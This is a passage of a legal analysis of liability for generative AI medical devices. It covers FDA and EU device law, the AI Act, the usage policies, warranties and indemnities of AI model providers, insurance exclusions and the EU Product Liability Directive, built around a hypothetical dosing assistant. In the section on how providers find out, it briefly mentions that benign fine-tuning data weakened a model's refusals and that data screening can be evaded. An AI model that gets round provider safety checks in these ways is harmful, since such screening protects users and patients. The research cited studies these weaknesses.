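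The FDA received hundreds of comments by the October deadline (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*). Groups representing healthcare providers asked it to hold technology companies responsible for the safety of generative AI medical devices, arguing that the companies that make the tools are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). Holding technology companies responsible would protect doctors, but it leaves open how to divide the work between the device maker and the company that trains the model.

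### Utah's staged test of AI prescribing

Some American states are experimenting with their own rules on who may prescribe. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (*Becker's Hospital Review*, October 2026) reports that Utah began a pilot on 5 October 2026 in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after the fact for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. Utah already allowed another company's AI to renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medications.

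The design limits both the number of possible errors and the harm each could do. Still, a few hundred cases can prove little. If the physician found no serious error in the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. After 500 without one, it could be as high as 0.6%. Those rates may be tolerable for an acne cream, but a hospital should wait longer before relaxing its checks on methotrexate.

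A state can change its own rules on prescribing, but it can't waive federal device law. Under the FDA's guidance, software that makes recommendations to patients is a device, so Utah's approval doesn't by itself settle the product's federal status.

### When a hospital changes the product

Responsibility can also move further down the chain. Under Article 16 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation, a company or hospital takes on the manufacturer's duties if it markets someone else's device under its own name, changes the intended purpose of a device already on the market, or modifies a device in a way that may affect its compliance with the law. A distributor or importer can put its own name on a device without becoming the manufacturer if it agrees with the original manufacturer that the latter will be identified on the label and keep its duties.

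As under the AI Act, a hospital that follows the instructions when loading its formulary into the dosing assistant is using the device as intended, but the children's hospital that loads cancer protocols has changed the intended purpose. The children's hospital would have to meet the manufacturer's obligations for that new use, including providing clinical evidence that the assistant is safe for children.

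Article 16 resembles the AI Act's rule on substantial modification, but its threshold for changes to the product is lower. The AI Act's rule applies to an unplanned change if it affects compliance or alters the intended purpose, whereas under Article 16 it's enough that the change may affect compliance. A hospital that replaces the assistant's retriever with its own and doesn't test the result might dispute that it has substantially modified an AI system, but it would struggle to show that the change couldn't affect the device's safety.

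A hospital that builds a dosing assistant from a general model is making a new medical device. Article 16 doesn't apply, because the model was never a medical device. Article 5(5) of the Regulation exempts hospitals from many formal duties for devices they make and use themselves. They must still meet the basic safety requirements, run a suitable quality system and justify why no equivalent product on the market meets their patients' needs. They also can't pass the device on to another organisation. As more companies get products like Prof. Valmed certified, hospitals will find it harder to justify building their own.

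### Device law and the AI Act together

The dosing assistant is in class IIa or above, so a notified body has to assess it, and that requirement also makes it a high-risk system under the AI Act. A version that a hospital makes for its own use under Article 5(5) of the Medical Device Regulation doesn't need that assessment, so it would probably fall outside this high-risk category, even if it gave the same answers.

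MDCG 2025-6 is the main guidance on how the two laws fit together. The EU's Medical Device Coordination Group, made up of national regulators' representatives, published it with the EU's AI Board in June 2025. It treats the manufacturer under device law as the provider under the AI Act. The software company would have to comply with both laws, but could keep one quality system and one set of technical documents, and the notified body could assess them together. Classification under the AI Act doesn't raise a product's class under device law.

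That guidance predates the 2026 amendment, which may remove some of the duplication before the AI Act's duties for devices begin in August 2028. Article 2(13) of the amended text, published by Osborne Clarke, lets the Commission limit duties where device law already gives equivalent protection, as long as this doesn't reduce the Act's overall protection. Digital Watch's *EU reaches provisional deal on targeted AI Act changes* reports that machinery received a broader exemption. In December 2025, the Commission separately proposed taking medical devices out of the direct scope of most high-risk duties as well.

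Device law already requires risk management, technical documents and monitoring after sale, so the Commission can make a reasonable case for limiting the AI Act's versions of these duties. Limiting the Act's rules on training data would be harder to justify, because the Medical Device Regulation contains nothing as specific. Article 2(13) does not allow the Commission to limit the hospital's duties as a deployer.

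The list does include Article 25, which requires suppliers of models and other components to agree in writing to help the maker of a high-risk system. This may be the most valuable duty in the Act for the software company, because device law requires a manufacturer to control its suppliers but doesn't generally require the suppliers to cooperate. If a notified body wants to inspect a supplier's premises, for example, a large model provider can refuse to sell on those terms. Because device law offers no equivalent protection, the Commission would have little basis for limiting the supplier's duty under Article 25.

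## What do model providers' contracts and usage policies require of their customers?

Model providers' contracts make the customer responsible for checking what the model writes. They also limit the provider's liability to little or nothing if a wrong answer injures someone. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) are unusually direct about added knowledge. They make a person who builds a custom version of ChatGPT by uploading documents "solely responsible", as between that person and OpenAI, for the documents and any output based on them.

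Customers accept a usage policy, which limits what they may do with the model, and business terms, which settle who pays when something goes wrong. Providers often rewrite the policies. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on 20 November 2026 and Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) on 12 November. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026), which cover developers who use its models through the API, date from 23 March.

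### May the dosing assistant use the model at all?

The terms for Google's interface forbid customers to use the service in clinical practice, to provide medical advice, or in any way that needs approval from a medical device regulator. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024) already contained the same wording. These terms don't govern Google's cloud platform, so the software company would have to check that platform's separate terms.

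OpenAI's position on medical use is less clear. Its service terms disclaim any intent for customers to diagnose or treat health conditions with its services, but they don't ban such use and make customers who use the services in medicine responsible for obeying the law. The disclaimer is useful to OpenAI because a product's declared purpose largely decides whether it is a medical device, and similar exclusions can affect classification under the AI Act. But OpenAI also sells ChatGPT for Healthcare, whose users must not analyse medical images or signals with it, or rely "primarily or solely" on its output. Those conditions closely match the American test for software that advises doctors without being a device, so OpenAI seems to have written them to keep the product outside device law.

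OpenAI's usage policy also bars companies from building or offering tools that give others tailored advice requiring a licence "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". The October 2025 version had prohibited the "provision" of such advice, and the law firm Baker Donelson, in *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, read it as an attempt to limit liability for the model's output. The new wording is aimed at the downstream company. A dosing assistant that leaves the decision to a doctor probably complies, but one that answers patients directly with no professional involved would not. OpenAI doesn't define "appropriate involvement". A separate rule requires human review before anyone automates high-stakes actions in areas such as medicine, employment, credit and law.

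Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is the most detailed of the three. It sets conditions for "high-risk AI recommendations", and its medical category includes recommending or adjusting a medication, "including dose". A qualified person with the power to change the recommendation must meaningfully review it before anyone relies or acts on it. The reviewer needs a licence if the law requires one for the underlying activity, and remains responsible for whether the advice is right. The person affected must also be told that AI produced the recommendation.

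For the dosing assistant, the reviewer would normally be the doctor. A doctor who copies the number without opening the formulary passage has arguably not reviewed anything, and the software company can't see whether this happens. The patient must also be told about the AI, which the AI Act's corresponding duty doesn't require for the dosing assistant. Only the hospital talks to the patient, so the software company's contract must require the hospital to tell them.

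Anthropic's 2025 *Usage Policy update* applied the high-risk requirements only to consumer-facing outputs, not to dealings between businesses. They now apply to anyone who uses the model to make such a recommendation. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes the changes for health and finance as clarifications, but a company that sells to hospitals may have had no such duties before November.

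The policy's conditions don't apply where the model follows a fixed rule and "exercises no judgment about the individual". If a conventional program looked up the dose and the language model only passed on the drug and diagnosis that the doctor had entered, the company could argue that the model made no high-risk recommendation. That argument fails if the model has to infer the diagnosis from the doctor's question. If someone connected the assistant to an infusion pump, the pump or a controller independent of the model would have to enforce the dose limits.

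| Subject | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google's Gemini interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical use | Tailored advice needs a licensed professional's involvement | A qualified person reviews each recommendation | Clinical practice and medical advice prohibited |
| Legal and financial use | Same rule where the advice requires a licence | Same review for advice to an individual | No specific ban, but a warning not to rely on it for professional advice |
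| Telling people about the AI | No general duty in the usage policy, but the AI may not claim professional credentials | People who receive advice or a decision must be told, and public chatbots must identify themselves as AI | No general duty in these terms |
| Checking answers | Customer's sole responsibility | Customer's responsibility, and it must warn its users | Customer chooses suitable safety settings and factuality tools |

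Anthropic's distinction between information and advice will cause problems in law and finance. Explaining what a statute says is exempt from review, but applying it to a person's circumstances isn't. A chatbot like New York's MyCity would be giving advice whenever it answered a shopkeeper's question about a particular dispute with a worker. A finance assistant could explain what an index fund is without review, but a qualified person would have to review a personal recommendation to buy one. The employment category covers screening and ranking candidates, so the company using the recruitment assistant needs a reviewer and has to tell applicants that it uses AI.

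Some decisions in a person's favour don't need the review. If the law permits, an insurer can let the model approve a claim without a human check, but a decision to pay only part of the claim doesn't count as favourable.

### Whose words can train the model?

Usage policies also restrict where training examples come from. Suppose the software company downloads an open model, has too few pharmacists' notes to train it on, and asks Claude to write a few thousand more. Anthropic prohibits using Claude's outputs to train an AI model without its authorisation. OpenAI prohibits using its models' outputs to train models "intended as alternatives to or substitutes for" its own, and also prohibits using its models to grade or filter the training data for them.

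Whether a dosing model is a substitute for GPT is debatable, because it lacks GPT's general abilities but replaces GPT inside this product. OpenAI permits ordinary product development within these limits, and its business terms contain exceptions, so the company should get a written answer from OpenAI. The question will come up more often as OpenAI closes its fine-tuning service and its customers move to downloaded models. It doesn't arise with notes that the pharmacists wrote themselves.

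### What the provider promises about the answers

A warranty is a contractual promise about what a product is or does. In the May 2025 version of its Services Agreement, OpenAI warrants that its services will match their documentation in all material respects. Otherwise it supplies them "as is", with no promise that the output will be accurate. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* likewise disclaim any warranty that outputs are accurate or complete. A wrong methotrexate dose would therefore not by itself breach either contract. If the software company has promised the hospital accurate answers, only the software company is bound by that promise.

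Both providers require customers to evaluate outputs for their own use. Anthropic's customers must also tell their users not to rely on factual statements without checking them independently. This notice meets Anthropic's requirement, but it may give little protection to the company that displays it. Air Canada argued unsuccessfully that Jake Moffatt should have checked its chatbot's answer, and the MyCity chatbot contradicted its own warning in response to a reporter's question.

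Anthropic's terms took effect on 17 June 2025, according to *Anthropic Commercial Terms* on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such documents. OpenAI's agreement has changed since May 2025, and ConductAtlas lists the current version as effective from 1 January 2026. A customer should therefore check the clauses described here against the version it accepted.

### A cap in one direction

Anthropic's contract and OpenAI's 2025 version both limit each side's total liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, and both generally exclude indirect losses such as lost profits. Anthropic's cap applies to negligence and strict product liability as well as breach of contract. OpenAI's 2025 version lifts the cap for gross negligence and wilful misconduct, but Anthropic's clause has no such exception. According to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, an automated summary, OpenAI's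 current agreement keeps the twelve-month limit.

The cap looks even-handed until it is read together with the indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses. In both contracts the indemnities have no cap. Under OpenAI's 2025 agreement, the customer must cover third-party claims "related to" its own application. Suppose the software company pays OpenAI $50,000 a year, and a patient's injury leads to a judgment of $2 million:

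- If the patient recovers the money from the software company, and the company can prove that OpenAI broke the contract, it can normally get back at most $50,000, or 2.5% of the loss.
- If the patient recovers the money from OpenAI, OpenAI can ask the software company for the whole $2 million, plus reasonable legal fees.

The second claim isn't certain to succeed. The clause has no exception for faults in the model, but an arbitrator might read it more narrowly if the model alone had caused the injury.

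Anthropic asks for less on paper. Its customers must cover claims related to their inputs or other data, or to uses that break the usage policy or certain other restrictions. They needn't cover a claim to the extent that it arises from Anthropic's own breach of contract or violation of law. A company that had added nothing to the model might owe nothing if it followed the policy. But with retrieval, the software pastes formulary passages into the model's input, so a claim about a dose taken from such a passage is arguably related to that input. The clause makes no exception for passages that were correct.

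### Copyright promises, and how added knowledge shrinks them

The indemnities that providers give customers cover intellectual property claims. OpenAI or Anthropic may defend the software company and pay if a publisher sues because the model's answer copied a textbook, but neither has promised to do so if a patient sues over a dose.

There is a reasonable case for drawing the line there. The provider chose the training data and can estimate the copyright risk, but it doesn't know which hospitals will use the model or how. This justifies refusing to cover harm caused by an outdated formulary. The argument is less convincing when a model misreads dose tables in every product, since the provider is well placed to find and fix that fault.

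Even the copyright promise weakens as the customer adds things:

| What the customer did | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Supplied the corpus | Excludes claims to the extent that they arise from the customer's content | Excludes claims to the extent that they arise from the customer's inputs or data |
| Fine-tuned the model | Excludes output generated with training files the customer had no right to use, and claims arising from others' modifications of the service | Excludes claims to the extent that they arise from the customer's modifications or data |
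| Combined the output with other products | Excludes output used in combination with products OpenAI didn't supply | Excludes claims to the extent that they arise from the combination |
| Switched off safeguards | Excludes cases where the customer disabled, ignored or didn't use relevant safety, filtering or citation features | No separate exclusion, but bypassing guardrails without permission breaks the usage policy, and the promise covers only permitted use |

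Suppose the software company copied its dose tables from a commercial drug database without a licence. If the database's owner sues the company, neither provider has to help. If the owner also sues the provider, the company has to cover that claim.

The third row matters to nearly every downstream company. OpenAI's service terms withdraw protection "where" the customer used the output in combination with another company's products, which is the only way the dosing assistant uses it. Read literally, this exclusion would leave most business customers with no protection for output. An arbitrator would probably hesitate to apply it that broadly, but the company can't count on that. Anthropic excludes a claim only to the extent that the combination caused it.

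An earlier OpenAI contract, the *Business Terms*, explicitly excluded claims arising from "fine-tuning, customization, or modification" by anyone other than OpenAI, and from training data the customer supplied. The newer texts mention fine-tuning files only where the customer lacked the right to use them. As under the AI Act, it is unclear whether OpenAI or the customer "modifies" a model that the customer fine-tunes through OpenAI's interface.

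Microsoft set similar conditions when it extended its Customer Copyright Commitment to customers of its OpenAI service in November 2023. Those customers had to implement the safeguards in Microsoft's documentation, including content filters and testing. Such promises also generally exclude users of free versions, according to JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers*.

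A company that downloads an open model gets even less from its developer. Alibaba released Qwen3-8B under the Apache License 2.0, a standard open-source licence that has no list of forbidden uses and doesn't require review by a pharmacist. The licence provides the model without warranties, makes the user responsible for deciding whether it is suitable, and excludes the developer's liability as far as the law allows. The company can offer its own customers a warranty or an indemnity at its own risk.

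### How providers find out

Providers rely mostly on automated monitoring. Google logs paying customers' prompts and responses for a limited time to detect violations. Anthropic can ask customers to verify how they use the model, and can warn, slow down, suspend or cut off those it suspects of breaking the rules. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), but the total doesn't show how many of those accounts, if any, belonged to companies that had skipped a professional review.

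Logs are poor evidence on that point. They can show that the assistant recommended 15 mg of methotrexate, but not whether a pharmacist at the hospital then checked the answer. A provider could learn more by asking customers about their products before launch, as OpenAI once did. According to the change log in its usage policies, until October 2022 developers had to wait for approval of their applications, and until that November they had to register them. OpenAI then switched to monitoring for violations, but it suspended the toymaker FoloToy only after a consumer group had tested its toy bear.

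Suspension is a strong penalty that could also affect patients. OpenAI's 2025 agreement allows it to suspend access without prior notice where reasonably necessary, and Anthropic accepts no liability for losses that a suspension causes. If one hospital misuses the dosing assistant, the provider could suspend the software company's account, and every other hospital would lose the assistant too. Each hospital therefore needs another way to look up doses.

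When a customer fine-tunes a model through the provider's interface, the provider can also check the training data and the finished model. When OpenAI opened fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 Turbo in August 2023, it screened customers' training data with automated moderation tools. Its guide to supervised fine-tuning describes tests of the finished model in 13 safety categories, such as threats, self-harm and illicit activity. If too many answers in a category fail, OpenAI blocks the model.

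Neither check is designed to catch a wrong dose. There is no obvious reason a screen for harmful content would stop a pharmacist's note with an outdated schedule, or the everyday instructions that Qi and colleagues used to weaken GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals. Data screening can also fail when someone deliberately tries to evade it, as Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026). When a customer downloads a model, the developer can't check the training data or the resulting model.

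### Passing the duties to the hospital

Anthropic's policy covers everyone who submits inputs, including the users of products built on Claude. The doctors using the dosing assistant have probably never read it, so the software company has to write the policy's requirements into its own contracts.

Law Insider's *Common use of Anthropic Clause in Contracts* reproduces a clause from three software agreements. The clause binds the customer to "the most current version" of Anthropic's commercial terms. The customer also acknowledges, in almost the same words Anthropic uses with its own customers, that it shouldn't rely on factual statements in the output without checking them.

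A hospital that signed this clause would take on a lot of duties in one sentence. Those duties could change without the software company sending it anything, because Anthropic can change its terms by posting a new version with 30 days' notice. The clause also doesn't assign the practical work of reviewing doses, telling patients about the AI, and removing last year's formulary. A useful annex would name a person or department for each task, and set how long the software company keeps its logs and how much notice it gives before changing the model.

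The hospital should look for a gap between the contracts as well. If the software company also caps its liability at a year's fees, and the hospital pays $20,000 a year, the hospital could bear nearly all of a $2 million loss even if the company caused it.

### Who can negotiate

Large buyers can get different terms. The reseller Carahsoft offers US public bodies a version of Anthropic's contract that attaches the service-specific terms to the order and fixes them as of the order's start date, while ordinary customers have to accept later changes. OpenAI's equivalent contract includes a more detailed promise not to use customers' content for OpenAI's own purposes than the 2025 standard agreement does. Anthropic also tailors use restrictions for certain governments, and OpenAI grants selected partners exceptions to its usage policy.

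Even so, Anthropic's government version keeps the clause that makes customers responsible for evaluating outputs. If public bodies accept that clause, a small software company is unlikely to get it removed. It would do better to ask for a fixed model version, notice of changes, access to logs after an injury and a list of known failures. Granting those requests would cost the provider less than accepting liability and would do more to prevent injuries.

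Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* describes the terms of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as a way of shifting liability to users. The terms are plainly meant to do this, but few public decisions show how far they succeed. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms send most disputes to binding arbitration, which is usually private, so customers can seldom learn much from earlier cases.

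### When the insurer won't pay either

A small company that owes its model provider an uncapped indemnity would normally rely on insurance, but some insurers have begun to exclude AI. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The broadest applies to bodily injury, such as harm from a wrong dose. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion that applies to almost any use of AI, for use in several kinds of policy, including professional liability.

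Insurers don't have to add these exclusions, and a company may be able to buy separate cover for AI. But it can no longer assume that an ordinary policy covers the dosing assistant. It should ask its insurer in writing whether its policy covers the assistant and any losses it has agreed by contract to bear, since many policies restrict cover for such losses.

### People outside the contract

The patient who took methotrexate every day never agreed to a liability cap or to arbitration. The contract between the provider and the software company only divides the loss between those two, and the EU's new product liability rules bar companies from excluding their liability to victims. If the patient wins against the provider and the software company has neither money nor insurance, the provider bears the loss. Providers therefore have a financial reason to care whether their smaller customers are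 insured, though neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's usage policy requires insurance.

Contracts don't bind regulators either. The software company can't answer the FDA or a European notified body by pointing to a clause that makes the doctor responsible for checking each dose. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that its requirements apply alongside the law and don't replace it.

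## Who compensates an injured person under the EU's new product liability rules?

Under the EU's new product liability rules, a patient injured by the dosing assistant can claim full compensation from the software company, and also from the model provider if a defect in the model contributed. The patient doesn't have to prove that either company was careless. The rules come from the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which replaces a 1985 directive. The new directive makes clear that software is a product, whether customers install it or use it over the internet.

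### When and where the rules apply

A directive sets out what member states' laws must achieve, so the patient's claim will rest on national law, such as Germany's or Hungary's. The states have until 9 December 2026 to pass those laws, which must cover products first marketed after 8 December. The original wording was "after 9 December", which left products first marketed on that day outside both the old and new rules. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the date in May.

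Products already on the market stay under the 1985 directive. Januschewsky (2026) notes in *Neue Produkthaftung* that, until now, it was disputed whether software counted as a product. A company that launched its dosing assistant in November therefore has a better chance of avoiding strict liability (liability without fault). It may lose that advantage if an update substantially modifies the assistant, because the new Directive would then treat it as newly marketed on the day of the update. Replacing the foundation model might well count as a substantial modification.

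By late summer, Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had passed their laws and twelve other states had drafts, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). The law firm found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Germany's parliament passed its act on 8 October, and the government published it on 27 October. In Austria, a consultation on a draft ended on 12 November, but Januschewsky found no government bill before parliament on 4 December. At least four countries, and probably a few more, have therefore passed their laws.

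If a country misses the deadline, a patient there generally can't enforce the Directive directly against a company. Courts must still interpret existing national law consistently with the Directive as far as they can, and a patient who loses compensation because of the delay may have a claim against the state.

### Who counts as a manufacturer

| Party | Position under the Directive |
|---|---|
| Software company | Manufacturer of the finished product, liable for its defects and for those of any component it built in |
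| Model provider | Manufacturer of a component, liable if the model is defective and made the product defective |
| Importer or EU representative of a foreign manufacturer | Liable alongside that manufacturer |
| Hospital that uses the assistant as supplied | Not liable under the Directive, but possibly liable for negligence under national law |
| Hospital that builds its own assistant | Manufacturer |

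The Directive mentions AI systems but not AI models. However, a component can be any item, "tangible or intangible", that a manufacturer integrates into a product or connects to it. A foundation model fits that description, even if the software company accesses it through an interface.

Free and open-source software, including software published in an open repository, is exempt if its developer supplies it outside any commercial activity. If the assistant contains a defective model of that kind, the patient can claim from the software company but not from the model's developer. Alibaba's Qwen3 is harder to classify because it is free but comes from a large business that also sells AI services. Courts will have to decide when supplying such a model is a commercial activity.

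Medical device law spares hospitals many formal duties for devices they make for themselves (the last row of the table), but the Directive has no matching exemption. Its definition of a manufacturer includes anyone who develops a product for their own use, and its recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles) extend the Directive to products made for publicly funded services.

### Defect, damage and causation

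The patient has to prove a defect, an injury and a causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The test is what the public at large is entitled to expect, given the product's purpose, presentation, intended users and foreseeable use, including some foreseeable misuse.

A warning doesn't make an otherwise defective product safe, so a line under every answer saying that AI can make mistakes would do little to protect the software company from liability. The company also could not defend itself by arguing that nobody programmed the model to recommend daily methotrexate, because a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

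It's less clear how often an assistant may be wrong before it is defective. People don't expect medicines to be free of side effects, and a court might accept that a dosing tool with one dangerous answer in a million is as safe as anyone can expect. The Directive doesn't set an acceptable error rate, but it says that expectations are especially high for products such as life-sustaining medical devices. It also says that a court may find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. Every copy of a program is identical, so a patient who proves that one copy is defective could help patients elsewhere, although a company could argue that each hospital's assistant is different because it uses that hospital's formulary.

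The Directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless the property is used only for work, and the loss of data that isn't used professionally. Compensation for an injury includes the resulting financial losses, such as medical bills and lost wages. National law determines whether the injured person can also recover money for pain and suffering. A health insurer that has paid for the injured person's treatment can bring the claim instead, if national law or a contract transfers that right to the insurer.

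A doctor's carelessness doesn't reduce what the patient can recover from the manufacturers. If the doctor copied the daily dose without opening the formulary passage, the software company still owes the patient the full amount, and can at most ask the hospital for a contribution under national law. Only the patient's own fault, or the fault of someone the patient is responsible for, can reduce that amount.

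### Evidence and presumptions

A patient usually knows what dose the doctor prescribed but not why the assistant suggested it. Article 9 lets a court order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant shows the claim is plausible. In the methotrexate case, a prescription for daily tablets, blood tests showing poisoning and the doctor's account of using the assistant should be enough. The court could then order the software company to produce its logs, the passages its retriever fetched and its test results. It could also make the company compile a new document, such as a readable account of how the assistant produced the answer. Trade secrets don't block disclosure, but the court can restrict who sees them.

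This duty applies only to the defendant and only to evidence at its disposal. The European Union left disclosure by third parties to national law, so a patient who wants the model provider's test results has a good reason to sue the provider too. If the software company deleted a log after 30 days, the patient can't obtain it through disclosure.

The claimant gets more help from presumptions. A court must presume that the product was defective if:

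- the defendant fails to disclose evidence as the court ordered
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm
- the harm came from an obvious malfunction, for which the recitals give the example of a glass bottle exploding in normal use

The second presumption also covers a product that lacks legally required logging. The AI Act's logging rules won't apply to the dosing assistant until August 2028, so until then the patient would need to find a logging requirement in another law. Recommending a cancer dosing schedule to someone whose record shows only arthritis may be an obvious malfunction, but the company would argue that it wasn't obvious, because there was no visible failure such as an explosion and a pharmacist had to explain the mistake to the court.

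If the defect is established and the harm is typical of it, the court presumes that the defect caused the harm. Methotrexate poisoning is clearly a typical result of a recommendation to take the drug daily.

In technically complex cases, if proof would be excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The recitals mention machine learning as a source of such difficulty, and under them the claimant does not have to explain how the AI system works. Defendants can rebut all these presumptions. Reed Smith reports that Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that would make the presumption for complex cases easier to use, which may conflict with the Directive's ban on stricter or looser national rules.

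### Blaming the design, or a part nobody touched

A component's manufacturer is not liable under Article 11(1)(f) if it proves that the finished product's defect is attributable to that product's design, or to instructions it received from that product's manufacturer. If the retriever fetched the cancer schedule and the model only repeated it, the model's provider could argue that the model had no defect and that, even if it did, the software company's design caused the error.

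That argument fails if the model had the correct passage and misread it. Tests that trace a failure to its source can therefore also determine who pays. The provider carries the burden of proof, and a retired model it has kept could be its best evidence.

Liability is harder to assign when a failure arises only from the combination, as when safe documents lead a model to give an unsafe answer. A model that becomes dangerous when someone adds ordinary documents may well be defective itself, though its provider might blame the product's design. Article 7 requires courts to consider the foreseeable effect of other products used with the one at issue, and every model provider knows that its customers connect models to documents.

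Article 11(1)(g) protects someone who has substantially modified another company's finished product. That person is liable as a manufacturer, but can escape by proving that the defect relates to a part the modification didn't affect. (The Directive borrows the test for "substantial" from product safety law, where such a test exists, so the answer may match the AI Act's.) Take the children's hospital that loaded cancer protocols into an assistant made for adults with arthritis:

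- If a fault in the original login software shows a doctor the answer for a different patient, the hospital can probably use the defence.
- If the assistant misreads a dose given per kilogram, the hospital probably can't. It never touched the model, but it gave the model a task that the software company hadn't assessed.

Fine-tuning weakens this defence further. Unlike adding documents, it changes the model itself, and it can alter behaviour far from the subject of the training data. Whoever fine-tuned the model would therefore struggle to show that any part of its behaviour was unaffected.

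The software company can't use the defence, because it made its own product rather than modifying someone else's finished one. A manufacturer is liable for the components it builds into its product, so the company can't avoid liability by blaming the model, although the model provider can point to the product's design.

Two general defences are of limited use here. A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect arose after the launch, but not if it came from software or updates within the manufacturer's control, which covers most changes to a model offered through an interface. It can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available at the time. Researchers have published so much about wrong answers from language models that this defence will rarely work, and Finland doesn't allow it.

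### Is a wrong document a defective product?

Suppose the retriever and the model both worked, but the formulary contained the wrong dose. Under Recital 13, information is not a product, and neither is the content of digital files such as e-books. In slides on Germany's bill, the German medical technology association BVMed (2026) likewise treats AI systems and cloud software as products, but not the mere content of files. A publisher that sells a formulary as a PDF is therefore probably not strictly liable for a misprint.

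In the main precedent, *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a newspaper containing incorrect health advice was not a defective product. In December 2016 the Austrian newspaper *Kronen-Zeitung* advised readers with rheumatic pain to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader kept it on her ankle for about three hours and suffered a severe toxic skin reaction. The Court reasoned that the advice was a service and the paper only its medium, and that the mistake concerned neither the presentation nor the use of the paper itself. The publisher, the printer and the columnist were therefore not strictly liable, though the reader could still try to prove negligence.

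In most cases, the software company probably couldn't defend itself by arguing that its assistant, like the newspaper, accurately passed on somebody else's mistake. The argument is reasonable, but a newspaper with a bad health column still works as a newspaper, whereas a dosing assistant that gives wrong doses doesn't do the job it is sold for. The new Directive, which the Court didn't have in 2021, also lists the continuous supply of traffic data to a navigation system as an example of a "related service", and related services within the manufacturer's control count as components. A drug database that the software company supplies and keeps up to date looks very similar.

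A file that a hospital uploads once is less like that example. Under the recitals, a manufacturer also doesn't consent to a component merely by making it technically possible to connect one. But the software company invites every hospital to load a formulary, and the assistant is useless without one.

| Source of the wrong dose | Strict liability for the software company? |
|---|---|
| A doctor reads it in a PDF that the company merely distributes | Probably not, because of *Krone* and recital 13 |
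| The model misreads a correct formulary | Yes, if the error makes the product less safe than people can expect |
| A wrong pharmacist's note changed the model's weights in fine-tuning | Very likely, because the error is now in the software |
| The company's own drug database contains it | Probably, by analogy with traffic data |
| The hospital's uploaded formulary contains it | Unsettled |

The same wrong dose could therefore be a product defect if the company trained the model on it, but only information if the retriever fetched it. That distinction is hard to justify to a patient, and courts may avoid it by looking at the software's design instead. The patient's lawyer could argue that the assistant was defective because it accepted two formularies with conflicting doses, or because it had no fixed rule to block daily methotrexate for patients without cancer. This argument works for dangers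 the company should have foreseen, but less well for a formulary that misprints 12.5 mg a week as 17.5 mg, since both doses are plausible and no simple check would catch the mistake.

No court can have applied the new directive yet. In *Krone*, the Court of Justice interpreted the old directive, and only that court can settle how much of the ruling still applies under the new one.

### A €600,000 injury and an insolvent company

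If two companies are liable for the same damage, Article 12 makes them jointly and severally liable, so the patient can collect the whole sum from either. The companies then divide it between themselves under national law, and the Directive has no formula for that division.

Suppose the patient's harm comes to €600,000. The retriever fetched a confusing passage, the model misread it, and a court puts 70% of the fault on the software company and 30% on the model provider. Their shares are €420,000 and €180,000. The software company is insolvent, so the patient collects everything from the provider, which then tries to recover €420,000:

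| What the software company's creditors receive | Provider pays the patient | Provider recovers | Provider's final cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, because the company is solvent after all | €600,000 | €420,000 | €180,000 |
| 10 cents per euro | €600,000 | €42,000 | €558,000 |
| Nothing | €600,000 | €0 | €600,000 |

An indemnity from the software company hardly changes this. It might let the provider claim all €600,000 instead of €420,000, but at 10 cents per euro the extra claim is worth only €18,000.

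The patient would receive the same amount if the provider's share were 5%, as long as the provider is liable. But if the provider proves that the product's design caused the defect, the patient can claim only against the insolvent company, which pays 10 cents per euro. The patient then receives €60,000 and loses €540,000. Article 8(5) allows member states to set up compensation schemes for victims in this position, but doesn't require them to.

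So the patient's lawyers have good reason to look for even a small share of fault on the provider's part, and the provider has good reason to dispute it. If the software company is insolvent, either the provider or the injured patient must bear the loss. The provider chose to do business with that company, while the patient had no part in choosing it. That is a reason to make the provider pay everything even if it was only 30% at fault, though this may seem harsh.

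If the software company can pay, it compensates the patient and then claims €180,000 from the provider. Article 15 bans contract terms that limit liability to the injured person, but not terms that limit what one company owes another. A liability cap in the provider's terms could therefore leave the software company bearing most of the €180,000.

The Directive protects some small firms from such claims, but seldom the software company. If a micro or small enterprise supplies a software component, the manufacturer that builds it into a product can agree in advance not to seek repayment from that enterprise. This could help a start-up that sells a retriever to a large medical software company. It doesn't help a small company that builds on a large company's model, which is the usual arrangement in the AI supply chain.

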